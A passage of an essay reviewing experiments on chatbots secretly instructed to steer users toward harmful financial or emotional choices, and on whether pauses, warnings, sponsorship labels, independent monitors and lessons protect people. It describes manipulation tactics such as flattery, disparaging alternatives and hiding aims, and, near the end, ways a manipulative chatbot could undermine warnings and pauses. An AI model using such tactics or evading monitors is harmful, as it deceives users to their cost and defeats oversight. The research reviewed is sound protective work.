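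The researchers also fixed how often the AI was wrong, and its errors were unrelated to the stakes. Under those conditions, a person can learn roughly how far to trust it. But a misleading adviser could give excellent advice on a hundred small questions and a dishonest answer only on the £20,000 one. Its record would then give people good reason to trust it on the decision where a dishonest answer would do the most harm.

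Perhaps most importantly, the AI's advice did not depend on people's first answers, which is part of why deciding first is useful. If a participant chose the rice and the AI suggested replacing the broccoli, the disagreement gave her a reason to look at the photograph again. But a chatbot that can read someone's first answer can also argue with it. If Marta wrote that she needed the money for a new roof next spring, an honest chatbot would warn her about the five-year lock-in, while a dishonest one could tell her that investors "often find a buyer" if they need to leave early. By writing her answer first, as the forcing design requires, she would have shown the chatbot which objection it had to overcome.

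## Pauses and warnings when an AI is trying to manipulate

Premise 4 is that thinking during a pause exposes the manipulation and changes the choice. This is fairly plausible for an honest chatbot, since nobody designed its mistakes to stay convincing on reflection. In several recent experiments, though, people talked to chatbots instructed to steer them. These experiments mostly tested warnings, labels and disclosures, all of which add new information, and did not test waiting by itself.

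### Assistants with hidden aims

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical problems about money, such as which product to buy, or emotions, such as how to handle a conflict. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, talked to an AI assistant and rated them again. One version of the assistant was designed to help. A second was given a hidden aim that went against the user's interests, and a third was given such an aim plus a list of established psychological tactics.

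In the financial problems, people switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases after talking to the assistant that had a hidden aim but no list of tactics, compared with 28.3% after talking to the helpful one. (The paper's abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%.) In the emotional problems, the figures were 42.3% and 12.8%. Adding the list of tactics made no clear difference to how often people switched.

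The assistant with the list rarely used urgency, which appeared in 3.0% of its replies about money and 0.3% of its replies about emotions. It relied far more on making people feel good, diverting their attention and offering justifications. Conversational momentum may have helped, but the assistant can't have worked mainly by hurrying people, so a pause would have given them back little lost time.

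Most participants also had no particular reason to use a pause for checking. In the financial problems, 87% of those whose assistant had only a hidden aim found it helpful, and 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. Among those whose assistant also had the list of tactics, 29% mentioned such signs. The researchers didn't ask about motives directly, so more people may have had doubts they didn't mention.

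### Warnings at the moment of manipulation

If people don't become suspicious on their own, software could warn them. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 150 Americans, who used a chatbot to plan a week in Paris and then to prepare a work presentation about social media. In ten of its 28 replies across the two conversations, the chatbot had instructions to use a dark pattern: to flatter the user, favour a brand, claim human memories, slip in a topic the user hadn't raised, or give harmful advice, such as putting clients' names in the presentation.

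A decision followed each of these replies. In one, the chatbot warmly described a Paris hotel as a boutique gem and gave another a single flat sentence. Both hotels were real, and links to Google showed that the favoured one had lower ratings and cost more.

There were five groups of 30 people, and separate software checked every exchange for dark patterns. In two groups, when the software detected one, a cartoon dog beside the chat barked, named the suspected tactic and asked the user to reconsider. One of these groups could dismiss the warning immediately, while the other had to write a reply before continuing. Two more groups got a briefing on dark patterns before they started, and one of those also had to write an example of a manipulative message. The last group had no help.

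In the table, compliance is the share of the ten steered decisions in which people did what the chatbot favoured. People could also flag any message they found manipulative.

| Help | Compliance | Manipulative messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing an example | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warning that people could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
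| Warning that required a written reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

The researchers had predicted that the warning with a written reply would protect people best, but only the dismissable warning reduced compliance significantly compared with no help. This does not show that making people write does harm, because the two warning groups did not differ significantly. Going by the published standard deviations, the true gap between them could plausibly be anything from 20 points in favour of the dismissable warning to 1 point in favour of the written reply. The dismissable warning's benefit over no help could be as small as 8 points or as large as 28.

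Each person in the warning groups got about 13 warnings, about 4 of them after chatbot replies with no scripted manipulation. A few of those replies may have been manipulative anyway, since the chatbot improvised its wording. The second warning group had to write about a dozen responses in roughly half an hour, some of them to false alarms, and any text was accepted. They may have stopped taking the task seriously. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that writing competed for the attention people needed to examine the message, or that it led them to rationalise the chatbot's suggestion, but they didn't measure either.

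Flagging manipulative messages was the study's primary outcome, and no kind of help clearly improved it. Four in five participants never flagged one. Afterwards, people who had seen the dismissable warning were also no more likely than the unaided group to say that dark patterns were present. Their choices changed without any measurable rise in awareness, which fits poorly with premise 4, in which people see through the manipulation first and then choose differently. Flagging may be a poor measure of awareness, though, because someone who has just watched a dog bark at a message has little reason to flag it as well.

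It is also unclear how much of the change was an improvement. The hotel choice is the best test because one option was plainly worse value. The share of people who followed the chatbot on that choice fell from 50% without help to 13% with the dismissable warning. But in eight of the ten decisions, people accepted or declined a single suggestion, and accepting was not necessarily a mistake, even if the chatbot had, for example, recommended a museum just after complimenting the person's taste. The compliance figure leaves out responses to honest suggestions, so the warnings may have improved people's judgement or just made them turn down more of everything. It also counts decisions left unanswered at the end of a task as refusals.

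The original study of cognitive forcing found that making people stop and think reduced their overreliance on an honest AI. AI Watchdog found no sign that this works better than a plain warning when the AI is manipulative. People could dismiss the plain warning after a moment, and stopping them for longer did not clearly help. This suggests that the information in the warning mattered more than the pause, but the study had no group whose chat froze without a warning, so it could not properly compare the two.

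### Naming the tactics and the hidden aim

DISARM, the chat interface that Smith and colleagues built, names the manipulation tactic in each message, highlights the words that use it and describes the hidden aim it may serve. In the main experiment, 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice on one of eight topics and exchanged at least seven messages with it. The chatbot was secretly steering them towards a harmful belief. If someone asked about managing money, for instance, it might nudge them towards high-risk decisions.

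People rated the belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Their ratings moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a reduction of 78%. After allowing for differences between topics, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction was 7.9 to 16.3 points. This effect is larger and better established than AI Watchdog's, although it concerns beliefs rather than choices.

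People with DISARM thought much worse of the chatbot's ethics and intentions, but their willingness to act on its advice fell only about 60% as much, measured in standard deviations. The warnings also did not affect how confident people became in their beliefs.

DISARM included a compulsory pause. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice in the middle of the screen warned that the chatbot could be manipulative and named the kind of pressure in its latest message. A short tutorial followed, after which people could open the explanations or ignore them. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they can't credit the result to any one component, so the experiment doesn't show what the pause contributed.

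The interruption may have helped mainly by making sure people saw the information. In an earlier trial with 12 people, few used a detailed panel beside the conversation, and some called it overwhelming. But stopping the chat may also have given people time to reread the first three replies as attempts at persuasion. A comparison group whose chat froze without explanation for the length of the tutorial would help separate these effects.

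The timing of an interruption also matters, because a badly timed pause could make a good warning ineffective. Some people in the early trial saw the warning before they had finished reading the message it was about, so the researchers delayed it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe brain-imaging research in which people disregarded many warnings that interrupted another task, but far fewer when the same warnings came at a quieter moment.

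The largest obstacle to using DISARM outside the laboratory is that it relies on the chatbot to disclose its plan, which a real manipulator won't do. Before each reply, the chatbot wrote down which tactic and aim it would use, and the interface showed this to users. Smith and colleagues tried using an AI model to identify the tactics from the text alone, but its agreement with two human readers was close to chance (kappa between 0.01 and 0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The two readers agreed only moderately with each other. AI Watchdog's software did much better, probably because its chatbot used blatant tactics, such as claiming to remember the smell of fresh bread.

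Every chatbot in the DISARM experiment was manipulative, so the warnings were always justified. An honest adviser with the same warnings under its messages might also have lost much of its influence. People who have just read that a chatbot is manipulating them may also be reluctant to admit to researchers that it changed their minds.

### Labels on sponsored recommendations

Regulators already require advertisements to be labeled, which is a simpler kind of disclosure. In the case of Marta's roof repairs, a "sponsored" label beside the bond would have shown her roughly what the chatbot left out, that somebody was paying for the recommendation.

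*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested such labels on 2,012 regular e-book readers, who each chose a book they expected to receive. The researchers secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. Others talked to one of five leading AI models, whose instructions varied by group.

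| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

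The share of people who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with a warning at the start and a label on each sponsored book, but this difference could be due to chance. Judging by the published standard errors, the true effect could be anywhere from no reduction to a reduction of about 12 points. The groups with and without labels also took part in separate studies a few weeks apart, which makes the comparison slightly less secure. More than half of the people shown labels still chose a sponsored book.

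The chatbots' methods help explain this. Their descriptions of sponsored books averaged 67 words more than those of other books, and they attached caveats to the alternatives or described them flatly. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot disparaged or neglected the others, although this is a correlation. A label shows that somebody paid to promote one book, but it doesn't make up for a flat description of another. Thinking it over for an evening wouldn't either, because the reader doesn't know what an even-handed description would have included.

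Salvi and colleagues also tested whether people changed their choice after learning about the steering. Participants first chose whether to keep their book or take a dollar, and 30% to 39% of each group kept the book. The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. In the three groups with a persuasive chatbot, the share keeping the book fell by only about 5 percentage points, so roughly one in seven of those who had kept it changed their minds.

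This result seems to count against premise 4's second claim, that people choose differently once they notice the manipulation, but it may have other explanations. Many people had chosen a book that nobody was promoting, so they had little reason to reconsider when they heard the news. In the group without labels or concealment, the fall was about 8 points among people with sponsored books, if everyone who switched had one. The researchers had also picked the sponsored books at random from lists of well-liked titles, so a reader could reasonably still want hers. And she could only swap it for a dollar, not for the book she might have chosen without the chatbot.

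The DISARM experiment provides some evidence that disclosure works better when it comes early. At the end, Smith and colleagues told everyone what the chatbot had been trying to do. People who had seen warnings during the conversation still rated its advice lower than people who had only just found out. A bank that tells Marta about the commission before she has made up her mind may therefore influence her more than one that tells her the next day, though rating advice is different from deciding what to do with £20,000.

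### A short lesson in thinking first

Before they meet a manipulator, people could also learn to pause and check. *Think First, Verify Always* (Aydin, 2025) proposes that people work out their own preliminary answer before consulting an AI, and confirm anything important with an independent source before acting on it.

Aydin taught this to 76 Americans in a three-minute lesson, while 75 others had an equally long lesson on subjects such as passwords and software updates. On an 18-question quiz afterward, the first group scored 65.3% and the second 57.4%. The difference is about half a standard deviation and is unlikely to be due to chance.

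Some of the questions resembled real frauds. When an email apparently from the chief executive asked for gift cards, 80% of the first group and 65% of the second said they would check with him in person or through official channels. The groups barely differed on an urgent request to fill in a supplier's form, which 86% and 84% said they would check. The three email questions come closest to testing whether people pause under pressure, and they showed no statistically significant improvement overall.

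The trial provides little evidence about premise 4. It involved no manipulative AI and no imposed pause, and participants reported what they would do, rather than being observed doing it, just minutes after a lesson that had told them the right approach. The paper recommends that chatbots display "Think First, Verify Always" in place of their usual disclaimers, but the trial didn't test this, and a motto on a screen might have much less effect than a lesson.

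Larger studies of similar lessons are somewhat encouraging. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 33 experiments, with 37,075 people, in which learning about manipulation techniques made people better at telling reliable content from unreliable without making them distrustful in general. They also cite five studies in which lessons on emotional manipulation helped people recognise the tactic, but helped them tell true from false only if they were also reminded to think about accuracy. Most of this research used fixed messages such as social media posts, which don't change in response to the reader.

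### Reminders to take a break

Some lawmakers have chosen to make chatbots suggest a pause rather than impose one. Under California's SB 243, which covers companion chatbots, an operator that knows a user is a minor must by default show a notification at least every three hours during a continuing interaction, according to the enacted text in LegiScan's *Bill Text*. The notification must remind the user to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

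The three-hour reminder doesn't force anyone to stop. Whatever it does for young people who spend all evening with a chatbot, it probably wouldn't do much against manipulation. Participants in AI Watchdog finished the study in 30 to 40 minutes, and those in the DISARM study took about 30, so they would never have seen the reminder. It would also come too late for Marta, whose offer closes in twenty minutes. She is an adult using a budgeting app, and she already knows that she is talking to a machine, but she doesn't know that the machine's owner earns a commission.

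An earlier draft of the bill would have restricted chatbots' tactics directly. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, operators would have had to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from encouraging more use or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals. With only a reminder, users have to deal with those tactics themselves.

None of the experiments on manipulative chatbots included break reminders, so the effect of these reminders on manipulation is unknown. In the tests of the one sec app, the option to turn back worked better than the message, so a reminder with a button to end the conversation might work better than one that only offers advice.

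### The missing test of a bare delay

Researchers may not have tested yet whether a delay alone protects people against a manipulative AI. Poonsiriwong and colleagues believed theirs was the first controlled test of any defence against dark patterns in a live conversation with an AI, and it didn't test a delay alone. For now, claims that simply waiting protects people against manipulative chatbots rest on analogies with fraud, shopping and laboratory puzzles.

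*Worth the Wait?* (2026) found that long waits for answers from ordinary chatbots made users less likely to keep asking questions. Similar waits could help protect people from a manipulative AI, since a shorter conversation usually contains fewer persuasive claims. But Marta might also give up before asking whether she could withdraw her money early.

Waiting can also change what people write. One participant in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), whose chatbot took 20 seconds to give each answer, put as much information as possible into the first prompt to avoid sending a second. This is a sensible way to save time with an honest chatbot, but it would give a manipulative one more information about the user before it had said anything the user could object to.

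A longer delay just before the decision seems more promising than a short one before every reply. Chen and Gero dropped long waits from their own chatbot designs but thought they might suit tools meant to discourage continued use. Poonsiriwong and colleagues mention computer security research in which a design that briefly blocked a risky action made people two to three times more likely to make an informed decision. But that design was a structured pause, because it was meant to draw attention to a warning.

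The missing experiment would be fairly simple. Before making a final choice, people would get either no intervention, a silent wait, a warning they could dismiss at once, or the warning and the wait together. Half of each group would talk to a manipulative chatbot and half to an honest one. If the silent wait helps people notice manipulation, they should reject more of the manipulative advice but still accept the honest advice. If it only makes them lose interest, they should reject more of both.

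### How a manipulator could get around a pause

The chatbots in these experiments were not set up to counter warnings. The one in AI Watchdog followed a fixed schedule of tactics and had no instructions to respond to the barking dog. A more capable chatbot could tell the user that the dog barks at harmless messages, and nearly a third of its warnings were indeed false alarms. Some of the chatbots in Salvi and colleagues' experiment did something similar when they presented a book's sponsorship as a sign of its quality. A chatbot can also undermine a longer pause by sending notifications or pleading with a user who tries to leave, as companion apps do.

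The best response is to put the pause outside the chatbot's control, for example by having the bank hold the transfer while an employee calls Marta. The chatbot could still coach her in the meantime, as a fraudster would, but it couldn't hear the call. Ending the conversation during the pause would also help, if she doesn't reopen it.

Whoever runs the chatbot usually decides whether and when users get a pause. A company that profits from steering users can put the pause at the start of a conversation, where it doesn't hurt sales, or show a warning so often that nobody reads it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues therefore argue for a monitor independent of the chatbot's provider. But such a monitor has to read everything, and they cite a survey in which 82% of people considered their chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. In their experiment, people who trusted AI more complied more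 and reported less awareness of manipulation, so a company that collected the monitor's data might learn which users are easiest to steer.

The researchers recommend running the monitor on the user's own device, which their prototype did not yet do, and having outsiders audit it. The audit matters because the dismissable warning changed people's choices without making them noticeably more aware of manipulation. Someone who controlled the monitor could misuse the same warning to steer people away from a competitor's hotel.

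Warnings also tend to become less effective as people get used to them and stop looking, and varying their appearance only slows this. False alarms probably make it worse, and they would be far more common in everyday use than in the experiment, where more than a third of the replies were manipulative. In the group with dismissable warnings, the software detected about 87% of the scripted manipulation and gave a false alarm after about 23% of the other replies. If it performed equally well with a chatbot that produced one manipulative reply in 100, it would give about 9 correct warnings and 224 false ones per 1,000 replies, so about one warning in 27 would be correct.

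Manipulation may not be that rare if the definition includes every empty compliment. But warning users about a compliment helps them little and uses up attention they will need later. As with cognitive forcing, it is probably better to save warnings for advice that is expensive to follow or hard to reverse. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether rarer warnings stay effective for months.

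Smith and colleagues also worry that a warning system could reassure people that it is safe to keep talking to a manipulator. Of all the messages sent by people with DISARM, including those before the first notice, 40.5% showed no resistance and only 4.6% challenged the chatbot's motives. People who went along with the chatbot more often also moved further towards its aim, though they may have been easier to persuade to begin with. The study required everyone to send at least seven messages, so it couldn't show how many would have left. For some users, the most useful part of a warning might be a link to a different source of advice.

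Finally, a user who has time to check a claim may check it with the chatbot that made it. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people read experts' advice that an invented city should set money aside for the risks of a flood-barrier project, and decided whether to approve this budget. They then talked to an AI assistant whose only purpose was to present counterarguments, although it did not openly disagree with the experts. Most of those who had approved the budget now rejected it, whichever version of the assistant they used. The version with a neutral tone and no personal touches was the most persuasive, so a neutral tone does not show that an assistant is impartial.

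By design, neither the experts nor the assistant had the right answer, so changing sides was not a mistake. The study also had no group that decided twice without talking to the AI, so some people might have changed their minds anyway. But the order of events is worrying for Marta, because if her bank calls to warn her about the bond and she then asks the chatbot about the warning, she hears from the chatbot last.

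The bank can prevent this by repeating its warning on the screen where she confirms the payment. It can also ask her to use the pause to check with an outside source, so that she doesn't have to rely on anyone's arguments. For example, it can give her the deposit insurance scheme's number and ask her to ring it before the transfer goes through. Half of the people without warnings in AI Watchdog chose the worse hotel even though they could see its ratings with one click, so the opportunity to check isn't enough without a prompt to use it.
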